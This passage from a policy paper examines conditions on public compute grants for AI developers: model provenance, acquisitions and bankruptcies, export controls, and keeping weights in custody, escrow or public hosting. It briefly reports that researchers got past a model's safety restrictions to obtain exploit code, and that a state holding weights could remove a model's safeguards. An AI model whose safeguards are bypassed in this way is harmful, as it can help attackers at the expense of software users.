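The correlation is harder to dismiss, though twelve models give only 66 pairs, too few to establish how often unrelated models would score 0.927. Later evidence supports the method, since Zhang and Goldstein found that it identified 99.2 per cent of related pairs on LeaFBench at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. But at that rate, checking 1,000 unrelated pairs would produce about ten false matches. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu as a model of unclear origin.

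The accusers were anonymous and their analysis disappeared from GitHub, which made the claim easier to doubt but didn't change the numbers it reported. Early checkpoints and logs of the original run would have been better evidence for either side, because they could show whether training began from random weights. A compute contract can require those records in advance and name the test, the threshold and the testing laboratory, so that the two sides don't choose their methods after seeing the results.

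### Three definitions of a covered model

The contract has to define which later models its conditions cover. The narrowest definition covers any model that the developer started from all or part of the publicly trained weights. An inspector with access to both models can prove a breach with very strong evidence. This definition rarely covers too much, but it would include a large new model that reused one small component, so the contract might exempt models below a certain share of reused weights. It misses distillation completely, which is its main weakness.

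A definition based on outputs would cover any model that learned from the first model's answers. This would close the gap but be much harder to enforce, because similar answers can come from similar data. The state would need the developer's training data and a record of which model wrote each part. The definition would also cover too much unless the contract set a minimum amount of such training. Developers use their models to write code, filter data and grade answers, so almost every later model in the company could count. Once people publish the model's answers online, even a new model trained only on web pages may learn from some of them. A threshold such as 1 per cent of training tokens would exclude accidental use, though a small number of carefully chosen answers can still be valuable for training.

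The third option covers every model the developer releases before a certain date, or takes a share of all its AI revenue, whether or not the models descend from the publicly trained one. The state can prove a breach from release dates and accounts, without a provenance test. But this also covers models that did not benefit from the grant. If the large developer with $20 billion in annual revenue had to pay 1 per cent for three years, it would owe $600 million for $20 million of compute, and would presumably refuse the offer. A cap of three times the grant would limit the payment to $60 million. A definition by release date also misses models that the developer uses only internally, unless the contract counts internal use as a release.

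A combination seems better than any of these alone. The contract could cover models that share weights or exceed the threshold for outputs, and treat every model the developer releases or uses within three years as covered unless the developer shows otherwise. To show that a model is independent, the developer would give an inspector its data records and let the inspector compare the weights. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence, and comparing weights takes little compute. The definition still binds only the developer that signed, unless the contract separately extends the obligations to buyers.

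### The developer's case for an end date

If the conditions had no end date, they could still apply to a developer's model ten generations later. The developer would have to keep training data and old checkpoints indefinitely, and investors would have to price in a duty that never expires. Competitors that had paid for their own compute would not have these obligations.

The state's share of the total spending also shrinks with each version. If the state paid $20 million for version 1 and the developer spends $60 million of its own on each later one, the state has paid for 25 per cent of the total by version 2 and less than 8 per cent by version 5. Some of the technical evidence also becomes harder to detect with further training. After a model had been trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed 256 million tokens of queries to detect the original data order,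 about fifty times as many as they used for ordinary fine-tuned versions in the same group of models.

These are good reasons to end a revenue share or a duty to publish new versions after, say, three years. The duty should cover any derivative whose training began before that date, because otherwise the developer could finish a model early and hold it back until the deadline passed. These reasons are much weaker for ending a ban on selling the original weights abroad. The harm from such a sale doesn't depend on how much the developer has since spent on other models, so that ban should last as long as the weights remain sensitive.

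## Case histories: acquisition, insolvency and relocation

A compute contract binds the company that signed it. If another company buys that developer, hires its staff or acquires its models in a bankruptcy, it may get the models without taking on the obligations. The contract also becomes harder to enforce if the developer moves abroad.

### Four ways to take over a developer

In a share purchase, the acquired company keeps its contracts, so the conditions still bind it, but they don't normally bind the buyer. If the start-up in the $20 million example had promised to publish its next model, the buyer could move the engineers to its own staff and train the next model itself. The start-up would then have no new model to publish, and the buyer would have made no promise to publish the one it trained.

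In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which assets to take, such as the weights and the brand. American courts generally don't hold the buyer responsible for the seller's obligations. They make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take the obligations on, the deal amounts to a merger, the buyer is essentially a continuation of the seller's business, or the parties arranged the sale to escape a liability.

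A large company can also hire a developer's team and license its models without buying the developer or its assets. In an insolvency, a court supervises the sale of assets, and American courts can let the buyer take them free of earlier claims. In June 2026 a New York court authorised such sales in the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, and Google later bid for some of the airline's data, according to PPC Land (2026).

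| Route | Does the compute contract follow the model? | What the state can arrange in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | It stays with the company but doesn't bind the new owner | A right to approve any change of control |
| Asset purchase | Usually not | A ban on transferring the weights to anyone who hasn't accepted the conditions |
| Hiring the team and licensing the models | No | A clause that treats such a deal as a change of control |
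| Insolvency sale | Usually not | A registered security interest, or duties set by law |

A right to approve the buyer restores some of the leverage the state lost when the developer used up the GPU-hours. The buyer wants to close the deal, so the state can require it to sign the same conditions before giving approval. A golden share with a veto over sales has much the same effect. Both are less useful in an insolvency, when a court or administrator decides who gets the assets.

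A security interest is a claim on a particular asset, like a mortgage on a house. If the state records it in a public register, buyers' lawyers will find it, and buyers will normally want the state to release it before they pay.

### Unbabel's sale to an American company

Unbabel, a Portuguese translation company, won compute in the EU's 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge and had about a year to use it. On 22 August 2025 TransPerfect, an American company and the largest in the translation industry, announced that it had bought Unbabel for an undisclosed price (TransPerfect, 2025).

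Unbabel's chief executive, Vasco Pedro, told ECO News (*US company TransPerfect acquires Unbabel*) that he began to think about finding a larger partner at the previous year's Web Summit, a technology conference held in November. Unbabel then had more than half of its year of EU-provided compute left. If the contract had required Unbabel to report such plans, the EU could have raised the question of a sale while it was still providing compute.

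In June 2025, before the sale, Unbabel released two families of open-weight models, TOWER+ and EuroVLM, according to Slator's *TransPerfect buys Unbabel*. It isn't clear whether the EU's compute went into them, but people who have downloaded them keep them despite the change of owner. TransPerfect's co-chief executive told Slator that the combined research teams would develop Unbabel's main model, TowerLLM, adding languages and versions for particular industries. He expected this work to benefit clients and didn't mention publishing it.

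None of this suggests a breach, since the contest required only an open model or published findings. But if the European Commission had had the right to approve the buyer, it could have asked TransPerfect to publish later versions too, or to keep the research team in Lisbon for some years. Even without such a condition, Pedro expected the vast majority of staff to move to TransPerfect.

Such a right also has a drawback for the developer. Pedro said that news about an investor's doubts had made potential buyers ask what was going on, and an official who can block the deal indefinitely would probably worry them more. The contract could list the permitted grounds for objection and give the state 30 days to raise one, so that a buyer can judge the risk before making an offer.

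### Google's deal with Character.AI

Character.AI's service lets people chat with invented characters. In August 2024 the company gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its current language models, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, joined Google with some of the research team. ThePrint's *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* reports that the company's general counsel became interim chief executive. Google paid $2.7 billion, according to Siegler (2026) in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*.

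If Character.AI had trained those models on a compute grant, the grant's conditions would have stayed with the company after its founders left. Google would have had use of the models and the people who knew how to improve them. Because Google only licensed the weights and didn't buy the company, a ban on selling the weights or a right to approve a change of control might not have applied.

Siegler argues that the deal gutted Character.AI. In late 2026 the winning bids for the company's platform and a further licence came to about $52 million, less than 2 per cent of what Google had paid. Lawsuits and heavy running costs also reduced the company's value, so the departures explain only part of the fall. But a state with a claim on the company would have had far less to collect. The pattern partly repeated in September 2026, when Disney hired Character.AI's next chief executive, who took many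 of the technical staff with him. A month later Disney offered $20 million for a licence.

A state can write its contract to cover deals in which a company licenses a developer's weights and hires its researchers. For example, the contract could treat the deal as a change of control if the company hires a third of the researchers within six months. The state can't stop people from changing jobs, but it can require the developer to pay it out of the licence fee before passing the money on to shareholders. A start-up that had too little money to pay a court judgment may well be able to pay once it receives the fee.

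### The Character.AI auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It partly blamed its legal costs, but told the court that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The case involved no compute grant, but it is still a useful test of whether public authorities can impose duties on the buyer of an insolvent AI company.

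On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.ai and its users' data. But the standard sale contract the company filed three weeks later contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The judge had also indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules.

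The platform's first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company was one day old when Character.AI selected it. The proposed agreement didn't restrict how the buyer could use or resell users' information. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors. A state that wants promises from such a buyer should get the backer to guarantee them, because a new company may own nothing except the assets it has just bought.

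By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, and that the platform couldn't change hands without the safeguards that consumer and chatbot laws require.

They also asked the judge to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data. They cited two earlier Federal Trade Commission orders that required the owners of a children's diet app and a photo app to destroy models built with improperly obtained data (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Those orders show that American regulators can sometimes act against a model as well as the data behind it.

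Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai said the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. The sale still included the AI models. The states continued to object, and the judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

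The exclusion of children's accounts is a real change from the November terms. The states probably deserve some of the credit, though a court-appointed privacy ombudsman and hostile press coverage may also have helped. The states relied on laws that bind any owner of the platform, even one who buys it free of earlier claims. A ministry relying on a compute contract would lack that advantage.

If a developer becomes insolvent and the ministry has only its promise, the ministry would probably become an ordinary creditor. A legislature could avoid this by passing a short law binding whoever holds the weights to the conditions of the compute grant. Buyers would then know about the conditions before bidding, and would presumably bid less.

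A registered security interest would also have helped. Suppose Character.AI had owed a state $20 million, secured on the platform and its models. In an American bankruptcy sale, a secured creditor can normally bid what it is owed in place of cash. The state could have matched the winning offer with its $20 million claim and about $12 million in cash, then published the models or set its own terms for using them. If it did not want to own the business, it could have let the other bidder win and taken its $20 million from the sale price. The state has to register its interest when it awards the compute, before other lenders register theirs.

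### Collecting from a developer that has left

A developer can also take its model abroad without selling anything. The compute contract can name the courts that will hear a dispute (jurisdiction) and the country whose law they will apply (choice of law). The state would normally choose its own for both, and it may well win. But if the developer has moved its money and weights, a court in the new country has to recognise the judgment before the state can enforce it there.

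EU members recognize each other's court judgments almost automatically. Elsewhere, recognition depends on treaties and local law, and can take years. A state may do better with arbitration, in which both sides agree in advance to let a private tribunal decide. More than 170 countries, including the United States, China, India and Singapore, have joined the New York Convention of 1958. The convention requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions such as an unfair procedure or a conflict with public policy.

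Arbitration generally binds only parties that agreed to it, so a buyer of the weights must also sign the arbitration clause. Foreign courts can enforce an arbitral award of money more easily than an order to stop running a model, because they can seize a bank account without knowing which weights are on which machine.

Relocation complicates the choice between a contractual penalty and a fine. A statutory fine avoids the rule against excessive penalties in contracts, but courts commonly refuse to collect another country's fines. A contractual debt is easier to enforce abroad, unless it is so large that the foreign court treats it as a punishment. A state therefore needs a contractual claim against a developer that might leave, and can rely more on fines against one with a lot of property in the country.

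The simplest method is to seize what the developer leaves behind. If a tenth of the large developer's $20 billion in annual revenue comes from customers in the state's country, those customers pay it $2 billion a year. A court could order them to pay the state instead until it had recovered the $1.67 billion sanction. The start-up might leave almost nothing worth seizing. A state that suspects a start-up is about to move can ask a court to freeze its accounts, but the state needs evidence and has to act before the start-up moves its money.

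### Israel's price for moving know-how abroad

Israel charges companies that received public research grants if they move the resulting know-how out of the country. The rule comes from a 1984 law on industrial research, and the Israel Innovation Authority, which awards the grants, enforces it. A company needs the authority's consent before it transfers the know-how abroad. Since 2005 it has been able to get that consent by paying. For a sale of know-how, the basic formula is:

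payment = sale price × (grants received / total spending on the research)

The company pays at least the grants plus interest, less any royalties it has already paid. The maximum is six times the grants plus interest, or three times if the company keeps at least three-quarters of its research jobs in Israel for three years.

Suppose the start-up spent $80 million on its model, including $20 million of public compute, and sells it abroad for $1 billion. The state's share of the spending is 25 per cent, so the formula gives a payment of $250 million. Ignoring interest, the maximum reduces this to $120 million, or $60 million if the jobs stay. If the start-up sold the model for $30 million, the formula would give $7.5 million and the minimum would raise the payment to $20 million.

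This design addresses two problems with ordinary clawbacks. The payment falls due when the buyer's money arrives, so even a start-up can usually afford it. The payment also shrinks as the state's share of total spending falls. After three further versions at $60 million each, the start-up would owe about $77 million on a $1 billion sale.

The law also requires a foreign investor that acquires at least 5 per cent of a company that has received grants to sign an undertaking to follow the rules. Separate provisions cover licences to use the know-how abroad, so a deal like Google's with Character.AI could also require consent and a payment.

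Evidence on how well the rule works is limited. Israeli companies listed in the United States routinely warn investors that the rule could make the companies harder to sell, so managers take it seriously. Foreign companies have still continued to buy Israeli start-ups, and have often kept their research centres open. The lower maximum may encourage this, but buyers also want the engineers, who mostly live in Israel. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar companies with and without grants, and that comparison could be biased because founders who plan to sell abroad may refuse grants.

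Israel has also softened the rule over time. Before 2005 the law effectively prohibited transfers abroad, and the cap on payments came later. These changes suggest the government thought the stricter versions were doing more harm than good.

The rule would do little against secret transfers, whatever its effect on sales. A takeover is public and lawyers check the company's grants beforehand, but a founder can copy weights to a foreign server without telling anyone. A rich buyer may also be happy to make the payment, so a state that wants to keep a model in the country for security reasons needs the power to refuse a transfer.

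### Manus: from Beijing to Singapore to Meta

China used such a power against Meta's US$2 billion Manus deal after it had closed. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China.

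Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards. Meta said the deal fully complied with the law. In the spring of 2026 Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds and ordered the companies to undo it.

The companies complied in stages. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The founders were then looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. In August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since the purchase. In *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls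 through* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the outcome a rare unwinding of a cross-border technology deal.

Moving its headquarters to Singapore therefore didn't put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, even though both Manus and its buyer, Meta, were formally foreign companies. People can still have family and property in China after their company leaves, and Meta earns a lot of money from Chinese businesses that advertise abroad. A smaller country would have much less to threaten a company like Meta with.

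Beijing also couldn't restore the situation of December 2025. Manus had belonged to Meta for about five months before Meta cut its staff off from the data systems. Deleting files doesn't remove what Meta's engineers learned in that time. If the asset had been a set of weights, the state would have had to inspect Meta's machines or trust Meta's assurance that it had kept no copy. A state that reviews a deal before it closes avoids this problem.

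The intervention also made the law less predictable. A founder who moved a company out of China before selling it could reasonably have thought that only Singapore and the United States had jurisdiction over the sale. Buyers now have to consider where a company's technology came from as well as where it is registered.

### Export controls without a grant contract

The American government also restricted a developer's models without relying on a grant. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own employees. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

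The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safety restrictions and got it to write code that exploits software flaws. Anthropic's tests indicated that less capable models could also write such code, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls almost 20 days later, after Anthropic agreed to give the government access to its most advanced models before release, share information quickly about ways around its safety restrictions, and provide computing power for joint research. A ministry might well want the first two commitments as conditions of a compute grant. The government got them from a well-resourced developer without giving it any compute.

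The size of the threat helps explain this. If the two models had earned half the revenue of the large developer in the example, 20 days without them would have cost it about $550 million, slightly more than the $500 million it would gain from its breach. A suspension of about two months would cost as much as the $1.67 billion sanction, and the government wouldn't have to collect anything.

American export controls can also apply to American technology after it has left the country and changed owners, so they can bind a buyer that never signed a contract. But officials still have to find out who has a copy. The controls could support a ban on transferring model weights abroad, but they don't require a developer to publish a model or share its revenue, and they generally stop applying to information once it is public.

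The government's use of this power made the law much less predictable. In its letter lifting the controls, the government reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", without defining either case. Anthropic's customers had no warning and no say. In August five senators criticised an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" that gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. They asked which standards the government applied and how a company could challenge a decision.

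China's draft export controls of October 2026 would give companies more notice. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they list 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website or an app. Technology already public would be exempt. A company like Manus might have to apply before moving its technology to Singapore, instead of learning after the sale that Beijing objected.

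China could still change the draft list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect. Officials would decide each application, so a company can't know from the list whether it will get a licence.

A state that wants to back its compute conditions with export controls could reduce the uncertainty by naming the controls in the contract. The contract would set out which breaches could lead to a restriction on the model, how much notice the developer would get and where it could appeal. The state could keep a faster procedure for emergencies, such as an imminent transfer of the weights, with court review within days. The state would still have far more leverage than the repayment of $20 million would give it, and a developer could read the terms before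 accepting the compute.

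## Deployed systems: keeping weights in government custody or on public hosting

Under custody, a public body keeps the weights, or a copy of them, when training ends. The state can then test or publish the model without the developer's cooperation, and in some arrangements it can also switch the model off. Clawbacks, fines and export controls, by contrast, apply after the developer has taken its model away.

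### Four ways to hold the weights

Under sole custody, the state has the only copy. The developer may run the model with the state's permission, which the state can withdraw.

With an inspection copy, the state holds a duplicate of the weights and the developer keeps its own. Inspectors can test the duplicate on public machines, so the developer can't route their queries to a better-behaved model. Only the contract restricts how the developer uses or copies its own version.

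In escrow, a third party such as a bank or a national archive holds a copy of the weights and releases it if an event named in the contract occurs. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code in case a supplier fails. The third party should load the model, confirm that it works and compare its hash with the computing centre's record, because a developer could otherwise deposit an old version. American bankruptcy law often blocks clauses triggered by a bankruptcy filing, so a missed release date is a safer trigger.

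Under public-only hosting, the developer owns the model and sells access to it, but may run it only on public machines. The computing centre can count the tokens sold, which makes a revenue share much easier to check, and it can suspend the service after a breach.

| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Other copies | Export logs | Training on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole custody | The state, and the developer with permission | None may have left | Must cover every checkpoint from the start of training | Must be too costly to produce a substitute |
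| Inspection copy | Both | Allowed | Must show which version the developer took away | Doesn't affect the inspection |
| Escrow | The developer, and after a release event the state or the public | Allowed | Must identify the final version | Doesn't affect a promise to publish |
| Public-only hosting | The developer, on public machines | None may have left | Must cover every checkpoint and the hosting machines | Must be too costly for the developer and its customers |

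Escrow works well for enforcing a promise to publish because it removes most of what the developer would gain by breaking the promise. Suppose the large developer in the $20 million example would earn its $500 million evenly over two years by keeping the model private. If the third party publishes the weights 60 days after a missed release date, the developer gains only about $41 million. Anyone can see a missed date, so p is close to 1, and a penalty slightly above $41 million would be enough to deter the developer, compared with $500 million without escrow. But escrow covers only deposited versions, so the contract has to require the developer to add later ones.

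### Whether a copy has already left

Sole custody and public-only hosting fail if the developer has a copy of the weights elsewhere, and copying is quick. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on the national supercomputer Alps. The model takes up about 150 gigabytes, and the data centre's outside connection can carry 400 gigabits a second, so at full speed it could transfer the weights in three seconds. An ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit a second would take 20 minutes.

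A long training run also gives a developer many chances to copy the weights. The main Apertus run lasted about three months and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. The researchers ran it in software packages they put together themselves, as AI developers generally want to do, and a dishonest developer could hide an export program in such a package. During the project, web crawling from the centre looked so much like an attack that outside internet providers raised alerts. The centre has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

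Custody therefore has to start before training. The training machines could sit on a closed network, with one gateway that records the size and hash of every outgoing file. The centre could also cap outgoing data. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, copying out Apertus's weights would take five months, but the service could still send roughly 250 million tokens of ordinary answers each day. That would be enough for a research service but far too little for a busy commercial one.

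Even if no copy of the weights leaves government custody, the developer can train the model again, so the price of a second run limits how much power custody gives the state. The final Apertus run used over 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost over $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) assume commercial rates of $6 to $10 and include earlier experiments, so they estimate between $36 million and $100 million. A start-up may be unable to pay that, but a large developer would spend $100 million to gain $500 million. The contract can forbid a second run, but the state would then have to detect any such run in the developer's own data centres.

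### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a government holding a company's closed weights is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory.

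OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model that May. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the weights arrived in locked metal briefcases under armed guard. Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet. By August, Venado was on a classified network, and staff at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, could use the model there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats among the planned research. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, the same type that Alps uses.

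The government received a duplicate of the weights for its own use. OpenAI kept its copy and went on selling the model, so having the weights gave the government no leverage over the company. The laboratory's announcement describes research and doesn't mention inspection or enforcement. Still, the case shows that a leading developer will let its weights leave its own data centres if the security is strict enough and it wants the recipient as a customer.

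The laboratory's computing director told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start, but moving Venado to the classified network also cut off a number of scientific projects. That was a major reason for building two more machines, Mission and Vision. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) names Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the builder and Nvidia's Vera Rubin as the hardware.

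A copy of the weights held in custody also becomes outdated. OpenAI now marks o3 as no longer in production. If the government had kept o3's weights to enforce a promise, it would now hold a model that the company could easily do without.

Nobody seems to have published a case of sole custody over a model that a private developer trained on a compute grant, so the evidence for that arrangement comes from related cases like this one.

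### Apertus and its hosts

Apertus was trained on public compute and is publicly hosted, but its weights are not kept in government custody. The technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. The wider programme received grants of 10 million GPU-hours a year, according to Sanders and Schneier. Because the developers were public institutions, the case provides little evidence of how a private company would behave.

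The developers published almost everything in September 2025 so that outsiders can audit every step. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists the final weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and scripts for rebuilding the training data.

Several organisations then offered to run the model for others. Swisscom, the Swiss telecoms company, gave its business customers access through its own platform (Swisscom, 2025). CSCS launched a hosting service for its users with version 1.5, which it announced on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026).

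That service already has many of the controls that public-only hosting would need. According to CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service*, users must belong to an approved project and have a personal key, and the project can limit how many tokens each key may use. A Finnish public service works similarly, and CSC's *Aitta Terms Of Use* provides for immediate loss of access if a user shares a key, a sanction that a host can impose without going to court.

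But CSCS doesn't record prompts or answers. This protects researchers' privacy, but it also leaves the centre with no transcript to prove that someone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Automatic filters are a compromise. Public AI, a non-profit service that hosts Apertus for the general public, screened traffic for personal data, abuse and attempts to manipulate the model. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) puts the resulting delay at 5 to 8 per cent. A state could require similar filters and record only the requests they flag.

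A public host can also stop offering a model for ordinary reasons. CSCS withdrew the first version of Apertus on 21 October 2026, less than 14 months after its release. Anyone who still needs it can download it and run it elsewhere. If the state had held the only copy, those users would have lost access to it.

### What a year of hosting costs

CSCS charged 2.69 Swiss francs per node-hour from July 2026. A node on Alps has four GH200 chips, and the service splits the 70-billion-parameter Apertus across four chips, so one copy fills one node. Running it all year costs

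8,760 hours × CHF 2.69 = about CHF 23,600.

This rate is for research institutions, and a commercial provider would probably charge more. The money would pay for a copy that inspectors or a small research group could query at any time.

A service for the general public needs many more chips. Public AI planned for about 2,500 people using Apertus at once. It reserved 24 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for three months, at a cost of about $124,000 in cloud credits, or roughly $2.36 per chip-hour. At that rate, a year would cost $496,000. The credits lasted much longer than planned, so the true cost was lower. CUDO Compute, which sells such hosting, reports in *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* 1,000 simultaneous sessions on eight H100 chips, a broadly similar ratio of users to chips.

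The following table extends these figures to larger models and audiences:

| Service | Chips | Price used | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Apertus 70B at CSCS | 4 GH200 | CHF 2.69 per node-hour | CHF 23,600 |
| One copy of a model with a trillion parameters | 16 H100 | $2 per chip-hour | $280,000 |
| Apertus for 2,500 simultaneous users | 24 A100 | $124,000 per three months | $496,000 |
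| Apertus for 1 million simultaneous users | 9,600 A100 | The same | $198 million |

The estimate for the larger model assumes one byte per parameter, or 1,000 gigabytes. That is too much for one of CUDO Compute's eight-chip servers but fits on two. Staff cost extra, and three engineers at $200,000 each would cost more than the chips in Public AI's plan.

An inspection copy is therefore cheap compared with a $20 million compute grant, and escrow is even cheaper, because a stored file needs no AI chips until somebody tests or releases it. Public-only hosting is affordable for a model that serves researchers or civil servants. For a mass-market product, it would cost about ten times the grant every year and take up 9,600 chips; Alps has 10,752 GH200s in total. Customers could pay for the chips through access fees, but the state would first have to own or rent them, and a developer whose product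 became popular could fairly complain if the public machines ran out of capacity.

Long-term funding is another problem. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* explains that free access depends on donated computing time and advertising subsidies, and that the project hopes for long-term support from states and institutions. If a state requires a developer to use public machines, it should guarantee funding for those machines for as long as the condition lasts, because a budget cut could otherwise shut down a company that has met all its commitments.

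### Open release as the alternative

If a state mainly wants the public to have the model, it can require the developer to publish the weights, as the EU has asked the EUROPA consortium to do. Publication fulfils the duty to share and is easy to check, and the public keeps the model even if the developer goes bankrupt, moves abroad or is sold.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads after a year but remained weak on some key tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses the model for in-house translation, which keeps sensitive documents under the canton's control, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. If a sole custodian had held the weights, the canton would have had to send those documents to that custodian.

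The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that nobody can later control how people use the model. The Apertus developers may receive legal requests to remove someone's personal data, for example, but they can't change copies that other people have downloaded. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the download page for the first version, "strongly" advises users to download a filter every six months that removes such data from the model's answers, but also states that no filter is available yet. Even when there is one, users can ignore it, whereas a host could apply it to all its customers on the same day.

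A state that isn't sure whether a model is safe to publish can hold the weights while inspectors test it, and publish them six months later. If it publishes first and the tests reveal a serious danger, it can't get the copies back. That is a good reason to begin with escrow or an inspection copy when a model may have dangerous abilities. For a translation model, the delay probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

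### Theft and misuse by the state

Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If a well-guarded copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, a second copy with the same independent risk raises the chance of at least one theft to almost 4 per cent. The developer would bear most of the loss and would have to rely on the government's security as well as its own.

The risk depends a lot on how the custodian stores the copy. A copy in escrow can stay encrypted and offline, since nobody needs to run it day to day. The state, the developer and the third party could each hold part of the key, with any two parts needed to open the file. A thief would then have to break into two organisations as well as steal the disk. An inspection copy is harder to protect because inspectors have to run it. They could do so on a machine without an internet connection, as at Los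 Alamos, and lock the files away between tests.

Developers and citizens may also worry about the government itself, since a state that holds the weights can train the model further and remove its safeguards. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the American military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which a public-records lawsuit brought to light. The military had to ask OpenAI for this, and a company can decline. A ministry that held the weights could make the change itself, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it did so on a classified network.

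This danger would be smaller if the custodian were independent of the ministries that want to use the model and the contract limited the state to testing and release. Splitting the key would prevent officials from opening the files alone, and a court or national auditor could receive a log of every use. These safeguards depend on courts being able to hold the government to its own contract. Where they can't, open release offers more protection against a state monopoly, though it also gives the model to every other government and to criminals.

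Putting a public institution in charge doesn't guarantee democratic control either. Sanders and Schneier point out that the scientists behind Apertus deliberately kept the project independent of political institutions. That makes it harder for a minister to misuse the model, but also gives citizens less say over it than over a public water or electricity company.

### Whether strong developers would accept

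A company that could have trained the model without state help has little reason to give up the only copy of the weights for $20 million of compute. If the state insisted on sole custody, it would probably attract only developers with few alternatives, and their investors might object to the government holding the company's main asset.

The state could ask for less, such as an inspection copy or weights held in escrow, which would let the developer keep selling its model. The Los Alamos case suggests that even OpenAI will accept a duplicate on government premises when it values the relationship. A developer that intends to publish its weights loses very little by putting the same files in escrow first. If it refuses, the state has reason to doubt the promise to publish, and it learns this before providing any compute.

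The state can also offer more in return, such as electricity on the scale that several AI companies sought in Ohio. Losing a strong applicant may matter little. If the company would have trained the model without the compute grant, the state can give the GPU-hours to a developer that needs them and will leave a copy of its weights behind.
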